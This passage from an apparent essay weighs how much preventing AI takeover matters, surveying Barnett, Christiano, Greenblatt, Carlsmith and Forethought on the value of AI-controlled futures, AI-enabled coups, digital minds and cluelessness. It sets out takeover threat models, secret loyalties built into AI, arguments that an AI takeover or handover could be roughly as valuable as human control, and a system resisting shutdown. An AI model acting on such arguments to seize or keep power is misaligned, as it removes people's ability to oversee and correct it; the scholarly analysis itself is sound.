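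A more general argument for fragility, known as extremal Goodhart, is that two goals that lead to the same actions in ordinary cases can lead to different actions when someone pursues one of them to the extreme. A teacher who wants pupils to learn and a teacher who wants them to get high marks will give many of the same lessons, but with unlimited power the second would rewrite the exam to guarantee high marks. Similarly, an AI with slightly wrong goals and the resources of a galaxy might arrange matter in a way that is no better, by human standards, than a random arrangement.

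Carlsmith's main reply is that this argument applies to people too. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering, agree about most everyday decisions. But if they were given a galaxy, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. If small differences in values destroy nearly all value, most humans are paperclip maximisers from each other's point of view. Yudkowsky could answer that people would come to agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He himself thinks a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips.

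Fragility therefore lowers the value of both kinds of future, and w depends on which it lowers more. If a randomly chosen person would create a good future one time in 100 and a misaligned AI would do so one time in 10,000, w is 0.01. If the AI would do so one time in 200, w is 0.5.

### The case for considerable value

Barnett thinks that on the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, w might well be about 1. Part of his argument is that AI systems may be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, and their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has probably evolved more than once. Most theories also explain consciousness by the way a brain processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way.

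Odd goals wouldn't necessarily make AI lives worthless. Barnett thinks a person's desire for a luxury watch is no more noble than an AI's desire for a paperclip, and either could bring real satisfaction. If satisfying preferences is what matters, the AI might not even have to be conscious. He also doubts that the goals would be so odd, because AI systems learn largely from human writing and would probably pick up many human ideas about what is valuable.

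Barnett also argues that humans set a low standard for AI to match, because few people are total utilitarians. Most care mainly about their own and their families' comfort, and many would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of happy digital minds. He concludes that aligning AI with human preferences is "plausibly approximately neutral" on the total view, though he supports alignment work for the sake of people alive now.

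This conclusion requires more than uncertainty about AI. If an AI-controlled future is equally likely to be worthless or as good as ours, w averages 0.5. For w to average 1, there must also be a reasonable chance that AI systems would do much better than people.

Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, is less hopeful. He says AI successors could as easily be compared to companies as to children, the comparison that people who welcome them tend to make. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He also separates whether an AI's own welfare matters from whether it wants good things, two questions that sympathy for AI can lead people to confuse. An AI could deserve kindness and still fill the galaxy with worthless things. He thinks what an AI wants matters more for the long run, because that determines what else it creates.

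Christiano nevertheless guessed that unaligned AI, pursuing its own ends, might recover about 25 per cent of the value that would otherwise be lost. He added that further thought could move this figure to zero or to more than 90 per cent. If w is 0.25, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth 0.0075.

### Happiness as a by-product or a goal

Ryan Greenblatt objected in a reply that Barnett's post neglects where most of the value would come from. On the total view, he expects nearly all of it to come from people or AI systems who deliberately create good lives. A mind designed to be happy could have far more welfare per unit of computing power than a mind that was designed to run a factory and happens to be conscious.

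A minority might therefore create most of the value. Greenblatt imagines that people with 10 per cent of resources reflect carefully on morality and want to do as much good as possible, while the rest compete for status. The status-seekers might want land on Earth or the most beautiful stars, and might sell their computing power cheaply to the altruists.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there are 100 units of computing power. Each unit that someone devotes to creating good lives produces 100 units of value, and every other unit produces 1 as a by-product. If people devote 10 units to good lives, a human-controlled future is worth 1,090. An AI-controlled future is worth

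- 100 if the AI systems devote nothing to good lives, so w is about 0.09;
- 595 if they devote 5 units, so w is about 0.55;
- 2,080 if they devote 20 units, so w is about 1.9.

Barnett asked why we should expect humans to devote more to good lives than AI systems would. Greenblatt answered that he expects thoughtful people to converge on views fairly close to his own after long reflection, and that training may give AI systems messy and peculiar values. Even a system that tried to create good experiences might aim at ones he would consider a hundred times less valuable for the same computing power. He said he hadn't made a full case for human control.

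Barnett also pointed out that happiness is worth just as much if an AI creates it only for itself. A huge population of selfish but happy AI systems could then be better than 10 billion very rich humans. Greenblatt thought the welfare of either group would be tiny compared with what deliberate effort could produce. He also suspected that current training methods give AI systems preferences about what happens in the world rather than about their own experiences. If he is right, AI systems that got everything they wanted might still feel no happiness.

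Another commenter found it strange to expect unknown AI values to serve total utilitarianism better than human values would, when some humans are already total utilitarians. They proposed a toy model with a million possible sets of values. Humans hold a random selection of these sets, known to include yours, and AI systems hold another random selection. If each selection contains 1,000 sets with equal influence, people will devote a thousandth of the future to your values. The AI selection has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including your values, so AI systems will devote a millionth of the future to them on average. So w is 0.001. But this assumes that a near match is worth nothing. If most of the million sets would lead to futures you consider half as good as your ideal, w is close to 1.

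### Successors worth choosing

Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. The gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has w above 0.9.

Christiano's clearest example is a civilisation of aliens that evolve inside a computer simulation of something like the early Earth. If they evolved in much the same way as we did, it is hard to see why their values would be worse than ours. We could also test whether they would treat another civilisation as we were treating them, and hand over control only if they would. Christiano admits that the idea is crazy and that nobody could practically build AI this way. But it suggests that some unaligned AI would be a worthy successor, and that it is difficult to tell which.

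He would still much prefer aligned AI, because it keeps other options open. If people keep control, they can always decide later to hand it to a better successor, but they can't take it back once they've lost it.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually hand control to AI systems, because these could be wiser and more compassionate than any human and could change their values in response to good arguments. The essay compares three futures. In the best, AI systems discover the correct values and act on them. A compromise between reasonable moral views is worth less than a tenth of that, and the unguided future that the essay expects from humans is worth less than a tenth of the compromise. If the unguided future is worth 1, a handover that led to the compromise would have a w above 10. Making such a handover one percentage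 point less likely would then reduce expected value by more than 0.09.

These figures are guesses, and they apply only to AI systems that people have chosen. Bentham's Bulldog would first want strong evidence that the systems weren't scheming, a record of good decisions in less important matters, and proof that they could do philosophy well. A system that seized power would fail the first test. Seizing power against people's will is also some evidence that the system cares little about what others want, so w is probably much lower after a takeover than after a careful handover. Bentham's Bulldog also worries in the essay about amoral, profit-maximising AI gaining control of most of the world's resources.

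### Futures worse than nothing

An AI could create suffering on a vast scale without being cruel. It might build trillions of simpler systems to work for it. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides animals' behaviour, so the most efficient workers might be ones that can feel it. Humans evolved empathy partly because they had to live together, but an AI without rivals would have no such need and might see no reason to use resources to make its workers comfortable.

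How likely this is depends on what it takes to suffer. If fairly simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI would probably create huge numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, this would happen much less often. Partial success at alignment might also be dangerous. An AI that wanted to preserve the human species but didn't care how people felt could keep billions of them alive in misery.

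How much these possibilities matter depends on how much weight one gives to suffering. Suppose an AI-controlled future contains no happiness, but has one suffering mind for every hundred happy ones that people would have created. If suffering and happiness of the same intensity count equally, w is −0.01, barely different from the paperclip case. If suffering counts 200 times as much, w is −2, and lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth 0.03.

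But someone who gives suffering that much weight must apply the same standard to human control. People might mistreat digital minds too, and Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that it would be extremely hard to both align such minds and treat them ethically. If a human-controlled future is worth h instead of 1, the gain from preventing takeover is p(h − w). If h is −1 and w is 0, as it might be for a universe of paperclips, the human-controlled future is worse, and reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point lowers expected value by 0.01.

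### Deaths, rights and the human species

So far w has measured only the value of the long-run future, but a takeover could also kill people alive today. In a comment on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent, and said a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it didn't. If a takeover had a 50 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point would save 40 million lives on average, even if w were 1.

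Barnett accepts that alignment is clearly valuable for people alive now, but he thinks they also have a lot to gain from advanced AI, especially if it cures diseases and slows ageing. Someone with 40 years left to live might accept a one-in-three chance of being killed by AI if surviving meant living more than 60 more years, since two-thirds of 60 is 40. He cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which people might accept a risk that high in return for much higher consumption. If the benefit of extra consumption falls more quickly as consumption rises, people in the model become far more cautious, unless AI also lengthens their lives. This is an argument against long delays, but not against keeping control of the AI that people do build.

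Carlsmith distinguishes the worry that AI systems will violate people's rights, by killing them, robbing them and overthrowing their governments, from the worry that AI values will shape the future and leave it worthless. To show the difference, he imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They obey the law, are kind to their neighbours, and spend their own money filling their garages with paperclips. Most liberals would leave them alone, just as they would leave stamp collectors alone. But if the group broke into people's homes to steal metal, the victims would have every right to resist.

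So whether AI systems violate anyone's rights depends on how they gain their influence, while long-run value depends mostly on what they do with it. If they bought up the stars fairly and turned them into paperclips, w would be close to zero, even though they might have violated nobody's rights. But w might be 1 if they killed everyone and then built a wonderful civilisation, although they would have committed the worst crime in history. Carlsmith doesn't claim that misaligned AI would behave like his paperclip lovers. He also thinks we should show some respect for the preferences of AI systems that don't share our values, even if this isn't enough to make the future good.

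A person might also care whether humanity continues, apart from anyone's welfare. Barnett rejects this attitude as speciesist. He says its supporters would have to accept a century's delay in curing ageing, and so billions of early deaths, if the delay lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. But they needn't give humanity's survival unlimited weight. Someone who hopes their native language will survive doesn't have to think that speakers of other languages matter less, or that saving it would justify any sacrifice. If a person values humanity's survival a tenth as much as everything else in a human-controlled future, and a takeover would end humanity, then preventing the takeover has a value of 0.1p even when w is 1. A takeover that left a few million people living safely on Earth might preserve most of the value they place on humanity's survival.

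### When a takeover counts as survival

MacAskill and Trammell's S × F model counts only the futures in which we survive this century, so it works only if the value after "not surviving" is close to zero. Forethought treats any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero as not surviving, where 100 per cent is the value of the best feasible future. The threshold isn't exactly zero because very few takeovers would meet it, and nearly all current work on AI takeover would then count as an attempt to improve F, which isn't how most people think of it.

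The band is too narrow to change the expected value much. If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, the model gives an expected value of 0.08. The futures it leaves out have a total probability of 0.2 and are each worth at most 0.001, so including them would change the result by at most 0.0002.

The band is also narrow enough to exclude many of the takeovers described above. If a human-controlled future would achieve 10 per cent of the best feasible value, a takeover falls within the band only if w is between −0.01 and 0.01. At Christiano's guess of 0.25, the AI-controlled future would achieve 2.5 per cent of the best feasible value, which is 25 times the limit of 0.1 per cent. Futures full of suffering also fall outside the band if they are bad enough, so preventing them improves F and not S.

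Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of takeover and no other danger, and that a human-controlled future is worth 0.1. If takeover leaves a future worth nothing, S is 0.8, F is 0.1, and lowering the risk by one percentage point raises expected value by 0.001. If takeover leaves a future worth 0.04, humanity counts as certain to survive, so S is 1 and F is 0.088. The same reduction in risk then raises expected value by 0.0006, entirely by raising F.

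The gain from preventing a takeover falls smoothly as the value left after it rises, but the classification changes abruptly. Preventing a takeover that leaves 0.0009 is worth almost the same as preventing one that leaves 0.0011, yet the first counts as improving survival (S) and the second as improving the future given survival (F). So even if F deserves more attention than S, it doesn't follow that preventing takeover deserves less, because preventing takeover may be one way of raising F. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that the division can be unintuitive. They considered separating human-controlled futures from all others instead, but found that boundary too blurry and didn't think the value after loss of control would be close to zero.

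They also think some people should try to raise that value. If the chance of takeover is 20 per cent, raising w from 0 to 0.05 adds 0.01 to the expected value of the future, as much as lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point when w is 0. One way would be to choose goals for AI systems that would still lead to a fairly good future if the systems disempowered humanity. Forethought expects very few people to work on this, since hardly anyone wants to plan for what happens after an AI takeover.

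## If people keep control, how good would the future be?

Keeping control of advanced AI lets people shape the future, but it doesn't guarantee that they will shape it well. In Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and his colleagues argue that people could avoid extinction, end poverty and get most of what they want, and still miss most of the value within their reach. In the S × F model, S could be high while F, the expected value of the future if we survive, stays low. MacAskill once put F below 1 per cent. Some of the arguments in the series raised his estimate to close to 10 per cent, and after analysing them in more depth he settled on 5 to 10 per cent.

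Keeping control of AI can't be worth more than F, the value of the future people would go on to create, unless AI systems would create something worse than nothing.

### Why the target may be narrow

In "No Easy Eutopia", MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse define the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. For example, a future is worth 0.3 if it is as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it is worth more than 0.9.

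MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a world they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to live almost as they like. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. They think even this world probably isn't mostly great.

One of their reasons is that a single moral mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent society without anyone noticing. Most people in history lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and often even the victims didn't see that this was wrong. Today, the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare. Future people could make similar mistakes on a much larger scale, and often no choice will be safe on every reasonable view. For example, filling the galaxies with blissful minds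 that have no friendships and know nothing would lose almost all the possible value on some theories of welfare. But if only pleasure matters, creating rich, varied lives would waste most of their resources.

In an illustrative model by MacAskill and Moorhouse, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores only 0.03, even though each factor averages 0.5. The best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, scores about 0.64, so the average future is about 5 per cent as good. Only about one future in 160 is mostly great.

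The result depends heavily on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about population and suffering. If all five factors always had the same score as each other, the average future would be about 17 per cent as good as the best, and about one in eight futures would be mostly great.

The other reason comes from a review of moral theories. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. To achieve most of that value, people would also have to use those galaxies in almost exactly the right way, since the best uses of resources probably produce far more value than ordinary ones. In a survey the essay cites, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least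 twice as intense as their second most intense.

A ceiling on value might seem to make the target wider, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it usually doesn't:

- If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity adds only a tiny part of the total. Over so short a stretch the curve is almost straight, so value again grows in proportion to resources.
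- If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, and good and bad things count separately, tiny amounts of evil matter enormously. Suppose one star system of good things is enough to get halfway to the ceiling. One star system of bad things then does equally great harm, even in a civilisation that has filled 10²² star systems.
- If people first subtract the bad from the good and then apply the ceiling, the target does become wide. But a million galaxies of misery, balanced exactly by galaxies of happiness, would then become a mostly great future if someone added a single happy star system.

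### Isn't a good future good enough?

Many people would object that most plausible futures under human control are already good, and that common-sense utopia is about as good as anyone could ask for. Suppose that utopia is worth only 0.01, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. Then a 2 per cent chance of the best future and a 98 per cent chance of extinction would be better than utopia, which hardly anyone believes. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that preferring the gamble seems bizarre, but add that taking it could still be wrong because of the risk it would impose on other people.

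The opposing view, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "easygoing liberalism", is that a future in which people are rich and free is mostly great, whatever those people choose to do. They reject it because every precise version they can find has strange implications. But their own view has implications at least as strange, so this isn't a decisive reason to prefer it. Their method also works only for people who can rank every possible gamble consistently, and they accept that many people today probably can't. Someone who has no idea how to compare a galaxy of bliss with a happy Earth can't put a number on F.

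If we are unsure which moral view is right, our estimate of a future's value depends on how we compare the stakes across views. Suppose someone gives equal weight to three views, one on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 and two on which it is worth 0.8. The average is 0.53, so the world barely counts as mostly great. This average treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on all three views. If the gap is 1,000 times as important on the first view as on the other two, the weighted average falls to about 0.002. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour methods that give the first view extra weight, but they call such comparisons very thorny and don't insist on any conclusion.

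Life could still be good in a future with a low F. A future with 5 per cent of the best feasible value could be far better for everyone in it than any society so far, and losing it to extinction would be terrible. F measures how close the future comes to the best feasible one, which matters when people choose between making survival more likely and making the future better. If S and F are both 0.8, a one-point rise in either adds the same value.

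### Would people's values converge?

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but engineers build aeroplanes all the time. In "Convergence and Compromise", MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore ask whether most people with power would eventually discover what makes a future good and want to bring such a future about. Both are necessary, because people who know what is best may not care about achieving it.

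There are some reasons for hope. People with very different beliefs already agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom, and many societies have abolished slavery. Advanced AI could correct factual mistakes and find moral arguments that no human would have thought of. People might also become more generous as they become richer, because a second mansion adds less to someone's life than the first, while helping a second person does as much good as helping the first.

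MacAskill and Moorhouse find these reasons fairly weak. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on wanting them while disagreeing about what to use them for. Small disagreements now could become large ones later, just as two people who set out together are still close after ten metres but could be far apart after 100 miles. Moral progress has often depended on victims speaking up for themselves, which chickens can't do, and people could design digital minds never to complain. Wealth hasn't made billionaires especially generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return.

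Not everyone would follow good advice, either. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may choose AI advisers in the same way. A person will probably keep buying their partner birthday presents even if they suspect that years of moral reflection would persuade them to stop.

The main argument against expecting people's values to converge applies whether or not objective moral truths exist. People may find such truths so alien that they refuse to act on them, or they might avoid learning them at all. If there are no such truths, nothing would lead everyone to the same values. Even two people who wanted only to maximise happiness could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

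This argument assumes that only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great. If any free and prosperous society would be mostly great, people don't need to agree about which experiences are ideal, and the agreement that already exists may be enough.

The value of controlling AI also depends on the prospects for convergence. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three possibilities. The table lists them with made-up values for futures under human and AI control.

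| Who would converge under good conditions | Probability | Human control | AI control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Almost nobody | 45% | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Humans with each other, but not AI systems | 10% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Many humans and many AI systems | 45% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Control matters most in the middle row. Many people hold a view like the one in that row, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think their arguments make it less plausible, because what humans share is too vague to lead them all to the same narrow target. Anything strong enough to do that, such as an overwhelmingly good argument, might persuade AI systems too. With these numbers, human control is still better by about 0.094 on average, and just over half of that comes from the middle row, despite its low probability.

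### Could trade make up for disagreement?

If people can bargain, they don't all need the same values for the future to go well. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia, while a few want to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other galaxy. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted, even if the minority began with very little power. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this kind of bargaining the most likely way to reach a mostly great future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify.

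Advanced AI could make such bargains easier by searching for agreements that benefit everyone and enforcing them. People who care about digital minds could pay those who don't to treat these minds better, which might cost very little.

Trade works much less well between groups that all want as many resources as possible. If one group wants to fill the universe with bliss and another wants to fill it with monuments, neither will sell galaxies cheaply. Such groups might find a compromise. For example, people who value pleasure and people who value wisdom could create minds that are both happy and wise. Otherwise, each group gets roughly its original share of the resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with these unlimited wants as in the whole population. On that guess, if one person in 1,000 is an altruist of the right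 kind, the future might achieve about 1 per cent of its potential.

Threats are another danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. If people used 1 per cent of all resources to carry out such threats, and suffering counted the same as happiness, the future would lose only about two percentage points of its value. But if suffering counted 100 times as much, the future as a whole would be worse than nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied this problem closely and aren't sure any legal system could reliably prevent such threats.

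### More survival or a better future?

If F is as low as MacAskill thinks, improving the future may be more valuable than making survival more likely. With S at 0.95 and F at 0.05, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.0005 to expected value, while raising F by one percentage point adds 0.0095, which is 19 times as much.

MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional reductions in what is missing. At the same values, the shortfall in S is 0.05 and the shortfall in F is 0.95, so removing 1 per cent of each raises S by 0.0005 and F by 0.0095. The gain from F relative to the gain from S is

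S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

This makes the difference larger, because F has more room to rise.

| S | F | Gain from F relative to S, one point each | Gain from F relative to S, 1% of each shortfall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

The last row of Forethought's version of this comparison lists the two gains as 0.0001 and 0.9801, but they should be 0.000001 and 0.009801. Both printed figures are 100 times too large, so their ratio of 9,801 is still correct.

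After allowing for their uncertainty about S and F, MacAskill and Trammell judge that the problem of a poor future is about 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving. They also think it is 10 to 100 times more neglected. Most people don't want to die, so they will probably demand more protection as the dangers become obvious, but hardly anyone worries about how people will use distant galaxies.

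On the other hand, MacAskill and Trammell think it is 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on improving F, though they are least sure of this estimate. A single company can pay for alignment research, whereas rights for AI systems or rules for space would need laws and often treaties. People might also oppose such rights out of self-interest. Many of the problems will arise only after AI has transformed the world, so early work may be irrelevant by then. Advanced AI could also arrive before a new field has produced anything useful. MacAskill and Trammell's main reason for optimism is that they were once very sceptical about work on AI takeover for similar reasons, and now think they were wrong.

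Multiplying the three estimates makes work on F between 10 and 1,000 times as valuable as work on S. MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that the two are at least comparable in value, which is sensible given such rough estimates. If S were 0.65 and F were 0.5, for example, the problem of a poor future would be only 1.9 times as large. If it were also 10 times more neglected but 100 times harder to work on, improving F would be about a fifth as valuable as improving S.

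### What a narrow escape reveals

MacAskill and Trammell also argue that people who prevent a catastrophe should expect a worse future than they did before. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. F is 19 per cent in a well-run world and 1 per cent in a badly run one, for an average of 10 per cent. The risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent in the well-run world and 38 per cent in the badly run one.

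Suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if we hadn't prevented it. The chance that the world is badly run rises to

(0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.95

Expected F falls to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9 per cent. Preventing the catastrophe was worth only about a fifth of what it seemed to be when expected F was 10 per cent. Strictly, expected F should have started at about 12 per cent, because a world that survives is more likely to be the well-run one, so the fall is slightly larger.

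The effect is this large because most preventable catastrophes happen in the badly run world. If an action instead reduced risk by one percentage point in each world, it would save both equally often, and the average F of the futures saved would still be 10 per cent.

Risk from AI may depend less on how well people run the world than this example assumes. If aligning AI is simply a hard technical problem, even a wise society could face a high risk of takeover. MacAskill and Trammell also mention a possible effect in the other direction. If computers turn out to do far more with the same number of operations, AI may become dangerous sooner, but people who keep control of it could also create more value. They think the argument for a lower F is stronger, but admit this is debatable.

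### Who would hold control?

When a few people hold all the power, trade is much less likely to lead to a good future. If one person in 10,000 would eventually have the right values, there are about 800,000 such people today. A ruling group of 100 people chosen at random has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a lone dictator chosen the same way has a 0.01 per cent chance of being one. Real rulers aren't chosen at random, and the chances are lower still if the ambition that brings people to power makes them less likely to have good values.

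Advanced AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power. In the past, a coup needed many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this might change, which Forethought summarises. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to that leader rather than to the state. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people believe they control. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

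Democracy could also decay through gradual disempowerment, without a coup. MacAskill therefore opposes letting any single country, even a democracy, dominate the world after advanced AI arrives.

People who think that only their own values will lead to a good future might conclude that they should seek power themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would follow if nobody's values converged, but they argue that it is usually a poor strategy. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still have only a ten-millionth. If many people's values would converge, that person could probably do more good by reducing the risk of catastrophe or helping everyone make better decisions.

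### Could a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

Davidson has asked whether a takeover by people using AI could be worse than a takeover by AI itself, and the answer isn't obvious. MacAskill argues that people who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadists or psychopaths. A cruel ruler might torture enemies for pleasure, while an AI system whose goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to. Another difference is that companies train AI systems to be helpful and considerate.

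An AI system that seized power would have shown that its training failed in an important way, so the good behaviour of ordinary systems is weak evidence about how it would rule. A human dictator would at least be conscious, and would probably want some things that other people value, such as friendship. Palaces and a long life would take only a tiny fraction of the available resources, and a ruler with no other use for the rest might let other people use it well. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that selfish desires can be unlimited. A ruler might want a shrine on every planet or millions of happy copies of himself.

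Some readers of the draft essays believed that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is best and doing it. The dictator would have to want moral advice and follow it even when it was unwelcome, and an absolute ruler has less reason to do so than anyone else.

### Digital minds under human rule

If digital minds come to outnumber people, the value of a human-controlled future may depend mostly on how people treat them. Suppose there are 1,000 digital minds for every person, and the best possible life, human or digital, is worth 1. On the total view, if every person has such a life but the average digital life is worth 0.1, the future achieves about 10 per cent of its potential value. If the average digital life is slightly bad, at −0.01, the future has negative value, even though every person has the best possible life.

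MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people might treat digital minds the way they treat software today, as property that owners may use however they like. This could be a serious mistake without the minds suffering, because their lives might be much worse than they could have been, or because owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work. If death is bad in itself, switching off billions of them when they finish their tasks could be a disaster. People who profited from the minds' work would have a motive to believe that the minds feel nothing, and could train AI advisers to agree.

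Giving digital minds full political rights could also go wrong. They could multiply much faster than people and soon have most of the votes. Humanity would then lose control of its future through fair elections. This might destroy almost everything worthwhile on views that give special importance to human values. But on views that count digital minds equally, denying them the vote to keep people in control looks like minority rule. People might be able to protect digital minds from abuse without giving each of them a vote, but even this would be unjust on some moral views.

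### When obedience makes abuse easier

Aligning AI systems can also help people who want to abuse them, since someone who wanted to use AI to set up a dictatorship couldn't rely on a system that ignored orders. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) present this as a dilemma. They assume that people build AI that is much better than humans at practically all intellectual work and powerful enough to dominate humanity. Such an AI may take control itself if it is misaligned, but if it does what its users want, whoever commands it could take control instead.

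One malicious user can do much less harm if no system is strong enough to dominate everyone, or if many groups have systems of similar strength. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that when several people have such systems, any of them might try to subjugate the rest. Whether an attempt would succeed depends on how well the others could defend themselves.

They think researchers could, in principle, make AI safer without making it more useful to tyrants, so no one has to choose between the two catastrophes. But they argue that many current alignment techniques, and likely improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

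An example with made-up numbers shows when the trade is worth making. Suppose a new training method lowers the chance of AI takeover from 20 to 5 per cent, but raises the chance that a small group takes over from 5 to 15 per cent. The chance that many people share control rises from 75 to 80 per cent. If a future with shared control is worth 1, one under AI control is worth w and one under a small group is worth d, the method changes expected value by

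0.05 − 0.15w + 0.10d

If w and d are both 0.2, the method raises expected value by 0.04. If w is 0.2 but the small group would create a future worth −0.5, the method lowers expected value by 0.03.

Developers could reduce the risk of misuse by training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, as Forethought suggests. Such a system could still be aligned with its developers if they want it to behave this way. But the developers might themselves be planning a coup, so outsiders would need to check what goals they had given the system. A system that refuses some orders is also harder to correct if its idea of a coup is wrong. For example, it might resist a legitimate new government that tried to shut it down. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore put particular weight on good governance, alongside technical work to make AI systems robust and keep them under control.

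## Can we know which actions help, and do tiny probabilities count?

In 2021, Greaves and colleagues gave OpenAI's work as an example of efforts to align AI with the right values. Five years later, the company was building some of the world's most capable AI systems, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. A donor who supported OpenAI in 2021 may have made AI safer or may have brought dangerous systems closer. Someone can agree that the long-run stakes are vast and still think we know too little about the effects of our actions for those stakes to guide what we do. Another objection is that even when we know an action helps, its chance of making a difference may be so small that it seems absurd to let it outweigh a guaranteed benefit.

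### Ignorance that cancels out and ignorance that doesn't

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves considers someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays people nearby by a few seconds, so some of them conceive different children, one of whom might become a murderous dictator. Such effects don't fade, and in reality they are unlikely to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, they will typically add up to about +80 or −80.

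But for every story in which helping her produces a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The expected value of these effects is therefore zero, so we can decide by considering only the help she receives. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

Greaves's argument relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Careless use of the principle leads to contradictions. A book on a shelf is either red or not, which gives red a probability of a half, but counting ten possible colours gives it a tenth. Greaves answers that the principle needs limits, and that abandoning it would also undermine the statistics behind medical trials. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails,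 which would make cluelessness a bigger problem than she believes.

Complex cluelessness arises when we have some reasons to expect an act's unforeseen effects to be better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's main example is giving out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children changes the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetric, so we can't assume they cancel out.

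Funding AI safety research has the same structure. Better training methods could make takeover less likely, but they could also make AI more useful, attract investment and speed up development. If they make AI more obedient, they also give more power to whoever commands it, possibly a future dictator. A donor has a specific reason to expect each of these effects.

### When neither option is better

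One could make a best estimate of each effect and act on the total. The alternative is to use imprecise probabilities, which means keeping all the reasonable estimates when the evidence doesn't favour one over another. The table applies this to a grant for safety research. The changes in probability are made up and given in millionths, and AI takeover and rule by a small group count as equally bad.

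| Estimate | Takeover risk removed by better methods | Takeover risk added by faster development | Added risk of rule by a small group | Net risk removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Optimistic | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Middle | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pessimistic | 2 | 4 | 2 | −4 |

A donor who uses only the middle estimate should make the grant. For a donor who keeps all three, the grant is better than doing nothing on two estimates and worse on the pessimistic one, so neither option is better overall. They aren't equally good either, because if they were, adding any small, certain benefit to the grant would make it the better choice. But adding a benefit worth as much as removing one millionth of risk would still leave the grant worse on the pessimistic estimate.

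The grant can be better on every estimate even if the estimates differ in the size of the effect. This would be the case if the pessimistic total were 0.5 instead of −4, although the highest total would still be 12 times the lowest.

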